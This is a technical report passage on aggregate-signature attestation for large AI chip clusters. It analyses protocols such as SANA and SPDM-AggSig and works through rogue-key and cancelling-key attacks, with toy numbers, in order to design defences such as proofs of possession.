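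Research on attesting large groups of devices began with small embedded devices, such as sensors and factory controllers, not data centres. In the earliest scheme, *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015), neighbouring devices check each other. When a device joins the network, it exchanges secret keys with its neighbours and shows them a certificate for its software. In each round, the devices form a tree. Every device sends its parent a hash of its software, protected with the key they share, and the parent compares the hash with the certified value. The parent adds up how many devices below it passed and how many took part, and sends both counts to its own parent. The device at the top signs the totals for the verifier.

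SEDA is fast because it needs hardly any public-key cryptography, and Asokan and colleagues simulated it with up to a million devices. In its basic form, the verifier learns only the counts, though an extension adds a list of the devices that failed. Every device that passes on results also needs trusted hardware, and an attacker who extracts the keys from one can falsify the results of the devices below it. In an AI cluster, the owner has physical access to every chip and may be the party under inspection. An owner who extracted the keys from the chip at the top of the tree could sign any totals.

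*Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) replaced the shared keys with a multi-signature. Each device signs its own software hash and the verifier's challenge, and the machines that combine the signatures need no trusted hardware. In a simulation with 50,000 devices, a round took 5.3 seconds. But the verifier's work stays constant only if all the devices run the same software, and the paper left mixed networks to future work.

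Three months later, the same group published a solution in *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016). A healthy device checks that its software hash is on an approved list, then signs a hash of the entire list instead of its own software hash. Two device types with completely different firmware can then sign the same bytes, called the default message, as long as both versions are on the list.

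### How SANA works

Besides the verifier and the aggregators, SANA has provers, which are the devices under inspection, and an owner, who installs the keys and maintains the approved list. One machine can have several of these roles. The verifier has to trust the owner and the provers' attestation hardware, but not the aggregators.

Before a round, the verifier asks the owner for an authorisation token. Each signs a random value from the other to prove its identity. If the owner agrees, it returns a token containing the approved hashes, a counter number and value, an expiry time and the owner's signature. It also sends the verifier the signed aggregate public key of all provers. The token prevents outsiders from starting rounds, which matters because one signature occupies a small embedded device for more than two seconds and a single request spreads through the entire network. Each prover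 stores the last counter value and rejects any that is not higher, so nobody can reuse an old token.

The verifier then picks a nonce N and sends it with the token to any aggregator, and the request spreads from there until it reaches every prover. Each prover checks the token and measures its own software. If the hash is on the approved list, the prover signs the default message:

M = hash of the approved list | N | counter number | counter value

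If it isn't, the prover signs a message with its actual software hash in place of the hash of the list, and includes that message and its public key in its response. The aggregators add up the signatures and merge the lists of exceptions as the responses travel back to the verifier.

Ambrosin and colleagues call the result an optimistic aggregate signature, because it is short if most devices are healthy. Like the general procedure in the IETF draft, it groups the signers by message. Let *apk* be the aggregate public key, K₁ to K_µ the sums of the keys that signed each of µ other messages m₁ to m_µ, and K_silent the sum of the keys that signed nothing. The verifier first works out which key the default message should match:

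apk_M = apk − K₁ − … − K_µ − K_silent

It then checks the combined signature σ:

e(P, σ) = e(apk_M, H(M)) · e(K₁, H(m₁)) · … · e(K_µ, H(m_µ))

SANA uses the same equation with the groups swapped, putting keys in G2 and signatures in G1. If the equation holds, the verifier knows what each listed exception signed and that all the other devices signed the default message. The response doesn't list the healthy devices.

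An aggregator can't hide an outdated device by leaving it off the list, because the device's key would then remain in apk_M although the device never signed M, and the equation would fail. The aggregator can still drop a device's signature and report the device as silent, but that can only make the network look worse than it is.

This holds only if the verifier makes sure that every key it subtracts belongs to a device on the register. In the toy example from the previous section, the three chips have the aggregate public key 56P and the message hashes to 45Q. An attacker with the secret key 5 could claim that a silent device has the key 51P. Subtracting it leaves 5P, and the attacker's signature, 5 × 45Q = 225Q = 23Q, passes as the signature of the entire network. Naming exceptions by their position on the register, without sending their keys, prevents the attack. Ambrosin and colleagues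 leave the check on subtracted keys to the verifier. Their security proof also requires every registrant to know the secret key behind its public key.

The signature scheme can subtract silent devices, but the published protocol built on it always runs the check with an empty list of them. As published, the protocol would therefore reject the example cluster because of its 10 silent chips. Implementers have to add a simple fix, which is to have aggregators report which of their devices did not answer.

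### The example cluster

With SANA's field sizes, a response takes 32 + 32w + 20µ bytes, where w is the number of devices with an unapproved configuration and µ is the number of different configurations among them. The first 32 bytes are the combined signature. In the example cluster, w is 100 and µ is 2, so the response takes 3,272 bytes. The keys of the 10 silent chips would add 320 bytes. The check takes four pairings, as calculated earlier.

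The formula allows 32 bytes for each public key, which seems too little. SANA's keys are points in G2, and a compressed G2 point on its curve takes 64 bytes, so a response with full keys would take about 6.5 kB. A chip's position on the register takes only three bytes, which is enough to number 100,000 chips. If the response uses positions instead of keys, with a 96-byte signature on BLS12-381 and two 48-byte hashes, it takes about 520 bytes for the example cluster, including the silent chips.

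The verifier also has to send the approved list to every chip. A list of a few hashes is negligible in size. But if memory repairs and similar differences produced 5,000 legitimate variants, the list would take 240 kB with SHA-384, and sending it to every chip would take 24 GB per round. Moving the repair state to a separate record keeps the list short.

### What the 2016 measurements cover

Ambrosin and colleagues implemented the signature scheme for TyTAN, a security architecture for small embedded devices, and for a small Amazon cloud server. They used the BN254 curve, which they rated at 128 bits of security. Cryptanalysts have since lowered that estimate to around 100 bits, so a new design would need a different curve, such as BLS12-381.

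| Operation | Embedded device (TyTAN) | Cloud server |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a message | 2,204 ms | 8.1 ms |
| Add one signature to another | 86 ms | 0.32 ms |
| Add one public key to another | not needed | 0.33 ms |
| Compute a pairing | not needed | 7.67 ms |

Their timing formula gives roughly 60 milliseconds for the example cluster's check on that server, about 30 times the earlier estimate for a recent laptop.

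SANA has run on large networks only in simulation. Ambrosin and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices in the OMNeT++ network simulator, replacing the cryptography with delays taken from the measurements. In one set of simulations, all the devices were small embedded ones, connected at 250 kilobits per second. In another, the aggregators were faster machines (half of them Raspberry Pis) with links of 5 megabits per second. With a fixed number of bad devices, the time for a round grew logarithmically with the network's size, because the branches of the tree work in parallel.

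The paper's main result is that attesting a million devices takes 2.5 seconds. This figure can only come from the simulations with faster aggregators. An embedded device takes 2.2 seconds just to sign. If embedded devices also combined the signatures, a tree with four branches at each node would need about ten levels for a million devices, and adding four signatures at each level would take another 3.4 seconds.

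An AI cluster has much faster chips and links, so 2.5 seconds is a poor guide to how long a round would take there. A chip that signed as fast as the server that Sie and colleagues tested would need 0.4 milliseconds instead of 2.2 seconds. Most of the round would then probably be spent waiting for slow or unresponsive chips, which the simulations were not designed to measure.

### Putting a limit on the exceptions

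The response grows with the number of bad devices. If 10,000 chips in the example cluster were outdated, the response would be about 320 kB by SANA's formula. Ambrosin and colleagues propose an extension for verifiers with very little computing power, such as smartphones. The verifier puts a threshold in the token, and the aggregators add signatures from bad devices up to that threshold and drop the rest. If signatures are missing, the combined signature fails the check, and the verifier concludes that there are too many bad devices.

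Transmission errors and sabotage can also cause the check to fail. The proposed solution keeps signatures on bad configurations separate from those on the default message, so the verifier can check them on their own. If they are valid and have reached the threshold, there really are too many bad devices. The verifier also learns which devices these are and what they run.

The verifier then loses its evidence about the healthy devices. Without a full list of the bad ones, it can't calculate apk_M, so it can't check the signature on the default message. With a threshold of 50 in the example cluster, it could prove that at least 50 chips run outdated firmware, but it couldn't verify anything about the 99,890 that don't.

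A cluster with a fixed register hardly needs the extension. Each chip is in one of four states (healthy, on either of the two old versions, or silent), so two bits can record its state. A complete record for 100,000 chips takes 25 kB, however many fail.

### What the verifier gives up

With SANA's default message, the chip decides whether its firmware is acceptable, rather than the verifier. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols and sorts them partly by who checks a device against the expected values. It puts SANA among the five in which the verifier sends those values and each device checks itself. In 15 others, a central verifier does the check.

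Ahmadi and colleagues note that self-checking requires a trust anchor in the device, meaning a protected part that other software can't alter. Ordinary attestation also needs one, to measure the firmware and guard the key. With self-checking, the protected part must also do the comparison, and a mistake there has wider consequences than one in the verifier's software. If the code compared only the first few bytes of each hash, every chip of that model would have the same flaw, and an attacker who found it could make the whole cluster sign the default message while running unapproved firmware. The verifier would see a perfect result and have no measurements to recheck. The manufacturer can't repair the comparison if it is in read-only memory, but if it is in updatable firmware, the verifier has to be sure that the operator can't replace it.

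The verifier also learns less about healthy chips. It knows that each one runs a version on the approved list, but not which version. If researchers later find a serious vulnerability in one approved version, the verifier can't check its records to see which chips were running it. An operator that wants to keep its configuration private may see this as an advantage.

A cluster with few firmware versions can avoid most of these problems by doing without the list. Each chip signs a hash of its shared measurements and the round's nonce, and chips with the current firmware produce the default message. In the example cluster, chips on the two old versions produce two other messages, so the check still takes four pairings and the list of exceptions stays the same. The verifier now compares the measurements itself. The chip only has to leave out the same fields every time, which is simpler than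 checking their contents.

This alternative becomes less attractive as the number of legitimate configurations grows, because each one needs another pairing and the verifier has to know which chips belong to it. Ambrosin and colleagues designed SANA's list for networks with hundreds of device types. An AI cluster usually contains many devices of only a few types, so signing the shared measurements directly is probably better there.

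### SPDM-AggSig: aggregation inside the standard protocol

AI accelerators support SPDM, a protocol that neither SANA nor SEDA uses. *Secure and Scalable Device Attestation Protocol with Aggregate Signature* (2025) proposes an extension of SPDM called SPDM-AggSig. The verifier communicates with one device, the group leader, which sends the challenge to the other members, collects their signatures and certificates, and returns them in combined form. The group's membership is fixed at deployment, and the devices communicate directly with one another, for instance over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its accelerator cards.

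SPDM-AggSig uses signatures that resemble Schnorr signatures on the P-256 and P-384 curves, which many devices already support. It doesn't use BLS or pairings. It replaces the usual chain of certificates with a single value of at most about 300 bytes, which the manufacturer computes from its secret key and the device's public key. Devices can sign different messages because the verifier computes a separate hash for each device.

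The experiments ran on a desktop with an Intel Core i5-13600KF processor and covered up to 1,000 devices. Compared with ordinary SPDM, which sent three 600-byte certificates per device, SPDM-AggSig reduced total computation by 84 per cent and communication by 96 per cent with 1,000 devices and P-384. Much of the reduction in communication comes from the smaller certificates rather than from combining signatures. The combined signature has a constant size, but the verifier also needs one curve point for each device. At 48 bytes or more per point, the points for 100,000 chips would take up at least 4.8 MB.

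These savings may not survive in a secure version, because anyone can forge signatures in the scheme as printed. A signature consists of a point σ₁ and a number σ₂, and the verifier checks that

σ₂·P = σ₁ + h₁·C + h₀h₁·pk_CA + pk

Here C is a public part of the certificate, pk_CA is the manufacturer's public key, pk is the device's public key, and h₀ and h₁ are hashes. A forger can choose any number as σ₂ and solve the equation for σ₁, since everything else is public. An ordinary Schnorr signature prevents this by including σ₁ in the hash, so that changing σ₁ also changes h₁. Neither hash in SPDM-AggSig includes σ₁. The published security proof doesn't rule out this forgery because it assumes that a forger's σ₁ and σ₂ have the same structure as an honest device's.

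Adding σ₁ to the hash would fix the signature, but the verifier would then need every device's σ₁ to compute the hashes, so the leader could no longer send just their sum. The devices could instead agree on a common value before signing, but that would bring back the extra round that BLS avoids.

SPDM-AggSig also requires an honest manufacturer, because the manufacturer issues the certificates, and its security analysis covers only outside attackers. That would not satisfy a state that suspects a rival's chip maker of cooperating with the operator. The leader is a single point of failure, and the proposal leaves backup leaders to future work.

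The message flow could still be useful with a different signature scheme. A group leader could use the same new SPDM messages to collect BLS signatures if the chips supported BLS. But the published flow covers only the proof of identity. It omits the request for measurements on the grounds that this would be easy to add, although each chip inserts its own nonce and hardware details in that step.

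## Registering keys and stopping rogue-key attacks

The two-pairing check tests the combined signature against the sum of the public keys on the list. An attacker who can choose one of those keys can therefore choose the sum. In a rogue-key attack, the attacker picks a key that cancels out the keys of honest devices. With one such key on a cluster's list, the attacker could forge a combined signature that passes the check for chips that never signed.

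### The attack in numbers

In the toy group of order 101, an honest chip has the secret key 17 and the public key 17P. An attacker sees 17P but, in a real group, could not work out 17 from it. The attacker picks the number 40, computes 40P − 17P and registers the result, 23P, as the public key of a second chip. The attacker doesn't know the matching secret key, 23, because finding it would require knowing 17.

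The two registered keys add to 40P, and the attacker knows the 40. Suppose the message hashes to 45Q, as before. The attacker computes 40 × 45 = 1,800, which reduces to 83 modulo the group order, and sends 83Q as the combined signature of both chips. The verifier finds that e(P, 83Q) = g^83 and e(40P, 45Q) = g^1800 = g^83, and accepts. If both chips had signed, they would have contributed 58Q and 25Q, which also add to 83Q. The forgery is the same point as the genuine signature, so nobody can tell them apart later.

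One rogue key can cancel any number of honest ones. In the example cluster, 100 chips run outdated firmware and 10 are silent. The operator could register a fictitious replacement chip whose key is 40P minus the sum of those 110 keys. The 111 keys then add up to 40P. The operator adds 40·H(M), where M is the default message, to the signatures of the 99,890 healthy chips, and the verifier accepts the result as proof that every chip is healthy. If the operator subtracted all 100,000 keys instead, no chip would have to sign.

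The attacker has to register after seeing the other keys, which is easy because they are public. However, the attacker can't sign anything with the rogue key alone. The attack also works only if the fictitious chip and its victims have supposedly signed the same message.

### Making every message different

The IETF draft by Boneh and colleagues includes three defences, two of which stop the attack by ensuring that no two signers sign the same message. In the basic scheme, the verifier rejects any aggregate that contains two equal messages. In the second scheme, called message augmentation, each signer puts its public key in front of the message before signing, so two chips with identical reports still sign different bytes.

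Suppose the message hashes to 45Q when prefixed with the honest key and to 80Q when prefixed with the rogue key. The attacker now needs 17 × 45Q + 23 × 80Q. Because 23 is 40 − 17, this equals 40 × 80Q − 17 × 35Q. The 17 no longer cancels, and the attacker can't compute the second term without it.

Neither scheme requires checking keys at registration. Cryptographers call this the plain public-key model, in which an attacker may register any point as a public key. The draft cites security proofs from 2003 for distinct messages and from 2007 for prefixed keys.

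Neither scheme allows the fast check, though. Under the basic scheme, healthy chips can't share a default message, because the verifier rejects any aggregate in which two chips signed the same message. If each chip prefixes its key to its message, the rest of the message can be the same, but the verifier still has to check 100,000 different inputs, which takes about 39 seconds instead of 0.06. Prefixing doesn't increase the amount of data, since the verifier already has the keys and can rebuild each message. It would suit a cluster whose chips sign distinct messages anyway.

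### Proof of possession

The draft's third scheme leaves the messages alone and checks the keys instead. When a chip registers, it sends a proof of possession, which is evidence that it holds the secret key behind its public key:

π = sk·H′(pk)

The proof π is the chip's BLS signature on its own public key pk, made with H′, a hash to the curve that the chip uses for nothing else. The registrar accepts the proof if e(P, π) = e(pk, H′(pk)). To register 23P, the attacker would have to compute 23·H′(23P) without knowing the secret key, 23.

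For years nobody had proved that this stops rogue keys. Earlier proofs for BLS multi-signatures assumed that everyone who registers a key reveals the secret key to the registrar, which real certificate authorities don't require. Ristenpart and Yilek (2007), in *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession*, replaced this assumption with a registered-key model. In their attack game, the attacker receives one honest public key, may ask its owner to sign messages, and may register any number of other keys that the registration procedure accepts. The attacker wins by producing a valid multi-signature that includes the honest key, on a message its owner never signed, if all the other keys are registered.

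Ristenpart and Yilek showed that anyone who wins this game could also solve the Diffie–Hellman problem behind BLS, which is to compute x·h from the points x·P and h without knowing x. The solver runs the forger with x·P as the honest key and answers the forger's hash queries so that the relevant hashes contain h. A forged multi-signature then contains x·h plus similar terms for the forger's own keys. The forger's proofs of possession contain those same terms, so the solver can subtract them to get x·h.

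The forger's chance of success is at most about 2.7(q + 1) times the solver's, where q is the number of signatures the forger has seen. The factor is the same in the proofs that assumed revealed secrets. The argument treats both hash functions as ideal random functions, a common simplification also used in the proofs for the other defences.

### Why the proof needs its own hash

If H′ were the same function as the H used for ordinary messages, the attacker could trick the honest chip into helping forge a proof. Suppose the bytes of the rogue key 23P hash to 12Q. The attacker gets the honest chip to sign those bytes as a message and receives 17 × 12Q = 204Q = 2Q. The attacker then computes 40 × 12Q = 480Q = 76Q and subtracts 2Q to get 74Q. This equals 23 × 12Q = 276Q, so the attacker has a valid proof for 23P without knowing its secret key.

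Ristenpart and Yilek found this flaw when they applied the standard certificate-request procedures to BLS multi-signatures. In those procedures, the applicant signs the request with the ordinary signing function. This is harmless for ordinary signatures, but a chip maker that reused its existing request routine for BLS keys would leave the cluster open to rogue-key attacks.

The draft requires the hash for messages and the hash for proofs to include different labels. Its recommended labels begin with "BLS_SIG_" for messages and "BLS_POP_" for proofs, so a signature made for one purpose is not valid for the other. A chip that signs only attestation messages in a fixed format might never sign the 48 bytes of someone else's key, but relying on this is risky because a later firmware version could add a command that signs arbitrary data.

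The hash must also depend on the key. If every chip proved possession by multiplying the same fixed point R by its secret, the attacker could subtract the honest chip's proof from 40·R and obtain a valid proof for 23P.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes as long as checking one BLS signature, so 100,000 proofs take 82 seconds on one core, or about 39 with batch verification. Each proof is 96 bytes if the keys are in G1, so the full set is 9.6 MB. The verifier does this work once and can then discard the proofs.

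Software can fail to check the proofs. The draft's function for checking a multi-signature takes only the keys, the message and the signature as inputs, so the calling program has to make sure that somebody has checked a proof for every key. Otherwise, according to the draft, the scheme offers no protection against forged aggregates. A developer who overlooked this step would not notice, because honest signatures pass either way.

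### Weighting the keys instead

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven wanted the fast check without any test at registration. They considered proofs about secret keys difficult to enforce in practice and a poor fit for cryptocurrencies, where anyone can create a key at any time. In their scheme, a hash of the complete list of signers' keys produces a coefficient between 1 and 2^128 for each signer. The aggregator multiplies each signature by its signer's coefficient before adding it, and the verifier does the same with the keys:

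σ = t₁·σ₁ + … + tₙ·σₙ

apk = t₁·pk₁ + … + tₙ·pkₙ

Suppose the coefficients for 17P and 23P are 3 and 5. The weighted sum is 3 × 17 + 5 × 23 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101, so the aggregate key is 65P. The attacker knows 40 but not 17. Since 23 = 40 − 17, the sum equals 5 × 40 − 2 × 17, which the attacker can't compute without knowing 17. The attacker could try to choose a key that fits the coefficients 3 and 5, but any change to the key changes the hash and therefore both coefficients.

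The security proof holds in the plain public-key model, but its guarantee is weaker than the one for proofs of possession. The proof has to run the forger twice with different coefficients and compare the results. If the best solver of the underlying problem succeeds with probability ε, the central step rules out only forgers whose success rate exceeds roughly the square root of ε. For example, if ε is one in a trillion, a forger could still succeed about one time in a million. The number of hash queries and signatures weakens the bound further. No known attack exploits this gap.

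Multiplying a key in G1 by a 128-bit coefficient should take about half as long as multiplying it by a full-length secret, or roughly 50 microseconds. For 100,000 keys that is about five seconds, although libraries have faster methods for large sums. The verifier can store the result if the same chips sign every time. The aggregators have to multiply 100,000 signatures each round, which takes about 11 seconds of computing in total.

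Chips that fail to respond cause more trouble than the arithmetic. The coefficients depend on the exact set of signers, so one missing chip changes all of them. Aggregators can't start combining signatures until they know the final set, and the verifier can't correct a stored aggregate key by subtracting the keys of the missing chips. Computing the coefficients once from all registered keys would avoid these problems, but the 2018 proof doesn't cover this. An attacker with many registered keys could look for a subset whose weighted sum cancels an honest key.

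| Defence | One-off work for 100,000 keys | Check in each round | Allows a default message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct messages | None | 39 s | No |
| Key in front of the message | None | 39 s | No |
| Proof of possession | 39 to 82 s | 0.06 s | Yes |
| Hashed coefficients | About 5 s | 2 pairings, plus about 5 s if the signers have changed | Yes |

All times are for one core and exclude the ordinary validity checks on each key, which every scheme needs. Proof of possession is the best choice for a cluster. The chips have to register anyway, and it adds only 82 seconds of work at registration while keeping the fast check and the ability to subtract exceptions.

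### How a chip would register

Today's AI chips have an ECDSA identity that their maker certified at the factory, but no BLS key. If a future chip supported both, it could use the ECDSA identity to introduce the BLS key:

1. The chip generates a BLS secret key inside its protected hardware. The IETF draft specifies a procedure that turns at least 32 secret random bytes into a nonzero key.
2. The registrar sends a nonce. The chip signs a statement with its ECDSA attestation key, containing the nonce, the new BLS public key and the proof of possession.
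3. The registrar validates the chip's certificate chain, looks up revocations, and checks the ECDSA signature and the proof. It also confirms that the BLS key is a valid nonzero point.
4. If neither the key nor the chip is already on the list, the registrar adds the key, gives it a position number and adds it to the aggregate public key.

The search for duplicates matters because proofs of possession don't stop an operator from copying a real chip's public key and proof and registering them again for a fictitious chip. The aggregator would then add the real chip's signature twice, and the verifier would count two healthy chips. The ECDSA statement also helps, because it ties each BLS key to one physical chip.

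The ECDSA statement and the proof of possession prevent different frauds. If the registrar required only the proof, the operator could generate keys on an ordinary computer and register them as chips. The statement alone would stop this, but an attacker who extracted even one chip's ECDSA key could use it to certify a rogue BLS key and then sign for the whole cluster. When the registrar requires both, that attacker can register only a BLS key whose secret it knows, and can use that key to sign for only one chip.

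Anyone who extracts a chip's BLS secret key can forge that chip's attestations, whatever firmware it runs. They can't forge attestations for other chips, because the combined signature needs a separate term from every chip and knowing one secret key doesn't help compute another chip's term. This depends on the chips' keys being independent. If the maker derived all of them from one master secret, extracting that secret would expose every chip's key.

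The registrar receives 24 MB of keys, proofs and signatures for 100,000 chips, and up to 512 MB of certificate chains. One core can check it all in a little over two minutes, with the proofs taking 82 seconds and the ECDSA signatures 44. Looking up revocations may take longer, but each chip goes through this only once.

A device would have to register again if its BLS key changed, as the H100's attestation key does whenever the chip's fuse measurements change. To keep registrations valid, a designer would have to generate the BLS key independently and store it, or derive it only from values that stay fixed.

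### Keeping the list up to date

To update the aggregate public key, the registrar adds the key of each new chip and subtracts the key of each revoked one, doing both for a replacement. One core can process a hundred replacements, including the new registrations, in well under a second. The registrar can also recompute the aggregate key from the full list after each batch to catch any mistakes.

Removals need more care than additions. As with exceptions, a request to remove a chip should name a position on the list rather than supply a key. The registrar also needs evidence that the chip has left the cluster. Otherwise, the operator of the example cluster could report the 10 silent chips as scrapped, and they would disappear from the list of exceptions while they kept running elsewhere. The verifier should fix the version of the list before sending the nonce, so that the operator can't choose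 which chips to remove after seeing which ones answer.

To recheck old rounds, a verifier has to keep the old versions of the list. If the registrar revokes a chip after a round, the chip's signature is still part of that round's aggregate. An archive that stored the individual signature can subtract it, as Boneh, Drijvers and Neven describe for cryptocurrency transactions. Without that signature, the verifier has to use the old sum of keys and ignore the revoked chip's statement. The other chips' statements remain as reliable as before.

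### Who can be trusted with the list

Whoever controls the list of registered keys can undo all these protections. SANA leaves the list to the network's owner, which is reasonable for a company checking its own sensors. But the owner of an AI cluster could accept one rogue key and produce a clean result in every round.

The simplest alternative is for each verifier to register the chips itself. With a thousand verifiers, each chip would have to be registered a thousand times, so the verifiers would probably prefer a shared list. Publishing each key with its proof takes 14.4 MB for 100,000 chips, and any verifier can recheck the proofs and add up the keys, so the list keeper can't insert a rogue key unnoticed.

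The proofs don't show whether each key belongs to a chip or whether the list is complete, so the verifiers would still have to trust the list keeper on both. Publishing the certificates would show that each key belongs to a chip, but it would also identify every device. A combined signature covers only registered chips, so an operator could keep 5,000 extra chips off the list and use them freely. Inspectors would have to find those by other means, such as counting the hardware.

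Verifiers must also still trust the chip maker, since a dishonest one could certify keys that exist only in software. With proofs of possession, each such key would add one fictitious healthy chip to the count, but none could hide the state of a real chip whose key is honest.

### What a formal analysis found in SANA

SANA's designers published the protocol with a security proof in 2016. In *One For All*, Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025) checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves that a protocol has a given security property or finds an attack. Tamarin assumes that the attacker controls the network and can read, block and alter every message. It treats cryptography as unbreakable except for weaknesses the user specifies.

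Nobody had modeled aggregate signatures in such a tool before, so the researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, built six models. The three validation models let the attacker do anything that the formal definition of a secure aggregate signature doesn't forbid. A proof in these models is strong but slow to find. The three attack-finding models start from perfect signatures and add known weaknesses. Each set has one version without dishonest keys or added weaknesses, one in which dishonest keys can behave strangely, and one with rogue-key attacks.

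The main property for SANA was that an accepted result correctly reflects what each honest device reported. Whether it held depended on how a verifier learns who the owner is, which the 2016 paper doesn't state. The paper says that every device under inspection receives the owner's public key in a secure environment, but it doesn't cover verifiers. Hofmeier and colleagues first assumed that verifiers start with only their own keys, since SANA presents attestation as a public service. Tamarin found an attack under that assumption.

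The attack exploits the conversation in which a verifier asks the owner for permission to start a round. The verifier has to sign a random value from the owner, but it can't tell whether the value really is random. An attacker can therefore send any text in its place and get the verifier's signature on it. The attack on a target verifier goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes a false authorisation token and a false aggregate public key, made up of the keys of other verifiers.
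2. When another verifier asks for permission, the attacker sends it these texts to sign.
3. The attacker presents the signatures to the target and names the other verifier as the owner. The target accepts, because the public-key directory links keys to names but not to roles.
4. The target starts its round. The attacker gets the other verifiers to sign false attestation responses in the same way and combines them.

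The target then accepts the network as healthy, although the list of devices is false and neither the owner nor any device took part.

The attack requires several verifiers to ask for permission at moments useful to the attacker, and signatures from that exchange must be able to pass as attestation signatures. SANA prevents this by prescribing an ordinary signature scheme for the exchange, but Hofmeier and colleagues think developers would probably use BLS for both to keep the code on small devices short. They could not try the attack on a real system because no implementation of SANA is public.

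SANA's designers confirmed that they had assumed verifiers know the owner's identity. With that assumption added, Tamarin proved the property in all six models. Hofmeier and colleagues then let the attacker add its own keys to the aggregate public key.

| What the verifier knows at the start | Keys on the list | Signature models | Is the accepted result correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own keys | All honest | Perfect signatures | No, attack found |
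| The owner's identity | All honest | All six | Yes, proved |
| The owner's identity | Some from the attacker | The four without rogue-key attacks | Yes, proved |
| The owner's identity | Some from the attacker | The two with rogue-key attacks | No, attack found |

Rogue keys are harmless as long as they can't get onto the list. Hofmeier and colleagues regard the last case as unrealistic for SANA, which prescribes a defence against rogue keys and has a trusted owner. That case is much closer to an AI cluster, where the operator supplies the chips and may want to cheat. There, the proof of possession has to keep rogue keys off the list, whereas SANA relies on the owner's honesty for this.

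The proofs cover networks of only two or three devices because Tamarin ran out of resources on large groups. They therefore don't rule out attacks that need more devices, although an attack on three devices also works on 100,000. Even for a much simpler test protocol, Tamarin could not prove within an hour that accepted messages were authentic when any number of signatures was allowed. With at most three signatures, it needed 72 seconds in the basic validation model and 10 seconds in the basic attack-finding model.

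The analysis also showed that SANA's authorisation token isn't tied to the verifier that requested it, so an attacker can pass a token to someone the owner would have refused. An AI cluster's protocol could prevent this by putting the verifier's name in the token. To prevent the larger attack, each verifier should receive the list keeper's public key in advance from someone other than the operator. Giving each kind of signature its own label, as SPDM and the proofs of possession do, would add a second defence, because a signature on a random value could then never pass as one on a token or a report.

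### Keys that cancel each other

Proof of possession doesn't stop an attacker who knows all the secret keys involved and has chosen them to add up to zero. In the toy group, the attacker registers 30P and 71P. Both keys are nonzero and both proofs are genuine, but the keys cancel because 30 + 71 = 101, which is equivalent to zero in this group. Their signatures on any common message also cancel. If the message hashes to 45Q, the signatures are 37Q and 64Q, which add up to 101Q, or zero. Hofmeier and colleagues call this the splitting-zero attack. The name refers to splitting the zero key, which verifiers already reject, into two keys that they accept.

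An aggregator can claim that both chips signed the default message without adding anything to the combined signature. The attack doesn't violate the usual definition of security because it doesn't forge any honest chip's signature. Although someone who knows both secrets could also have signed in the normal way, the attacker could register the two keys, delete the secrets, and still have two fictitious chips pass as healthy in every later round.

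The combined signature is also no longer evidence of what those two chips signed. If one record of a round listed them under the current firmware and another listed them under an old version, the same 96-byte signature would verify against both records.

Hofmeier and colleagues, citing the June 2022 version of the IETF draft, write that it has no countermeasure against rogue-key attacks. The July 2026 version does contain a relevant check, in which the verifier adds up the keys of all signers of the same message and rejects the aggregate if the sum is zero. Working through the draft's procedure with toy keys shows which cases this catches.

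| Keys that supposedly signed | Sum for each message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30P and 71P, same message | 0 | Rejected |
| 30P and 71P on one message, 17P on another | 0 and 17P | Rejected |
| 30P, 71P and 17P, same message | 17P | Accepted |
| 30P, 50P, 21P and 17P, same message | 17P | Accepted |

In both accepted cases, the honest chip's own signature, 58Q, passes as the signature of the whole group. The check therefore catches cancelling keys only when no other keys sign the same message. On a cluster, the cancelling keys would share the default message with 99,890 healthy chips, so the keys for that message would not sum to zero.

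A registrar can easily search the list for cancelling pairs. A point and its negative have the same first coordinate, so their compressed forms differ only in the sign bit. An attacker can avoid this check by using three keys, as in the last row of the table, or more. To exclude every case, the registrar would have to check every subset of the list, which is impossible for 100,000 keys. Requiring distinct messages or prefixed keys stops the attack, as Hofmeier and colleagues point out, but gives up the common message.

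Generating the keys in hardware is the practical defence. Chips that pick their secrets at random will almost never produce a set that cancels, and an operator can't arrange one without choosing the secrets. An attacker would need to attach keys of its own choosing to at least two certified identities, either by extracting the ECDSA keys from two chips or with the help of a dishonest maker.

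## Compressing the ECDSA signatures that chips already produce

The accelerators in today's data centres have ECDSA keys but no BLS keys, and nobody will replace 100,000 accelerators to save 9.6 MB of signatures. ECDSA signatures can't be aggregated by adding them together, as the verification equation shows.

To sign a report, a chip picks a fresh random number k and computes the point R = k·P. It hashes the report to a number h and publishes two numbers, r and s. The number r is the x-coordinate of R, and s = (h + r·sk)/k, where the division is modulo the group order. A valid signature satisfies

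s·R = h·P + r·pk

Each chip's s multiplies a different point R, so the sum of two chips' s values doesn't fit any equation the verifier could check.

There are four ways around this that need no new hardware. The verifier can check the signatures in batches, the chip maker can switch the firmware to Schnorr signatures on the same curve, the operator can supply a short proof that the signatures are valid, or an intermediary can check them and sign a summary.

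### One equation for many signatures

Dividing the equation by s gives R = u·P + v·pk, where u = h/s and v = r/s. The verifier normally does two multiplications per signature, u·P and v·pk. For n signatures, it could add up all the equations:

R₁ + … + Rₙ = (u₁ + … + uₙ)·P + v₁·pk₁ + … + vₙ·pkₙ

The terms with P merge, so n + 1 multiplications are enough instead of 2n. But two wrong signatures can cancel each other out in the sum. The same problem exists with BLS, where it is easier to see. In the toy group of order 101, chips A and B sign a common message, producing the signatures 12Q and 47Q. If somebody changes these to 17Q and 42Q, both signatures are wrong but their sum is still 59Q. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) describes this attack in general form, with a deviation D added to one signature and subtracted from another.

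Camenisch, Hohenberger and Pedersen, in *Batch Verification of Short Signatures*, define batch verification to exclude this. A batch check must accept if every signature is valid and must reject, except with negligible probability, if any is invalid. Checking a BLS aggregate gives a weaker guarantee, called screening, which shows that every chip signed its message, although the individual signatures may be invalid. Screening is enough for a verifier who keeps only the aggregate, but not for an archive that stores the separate signatures, because one of them may fail when checked alone.

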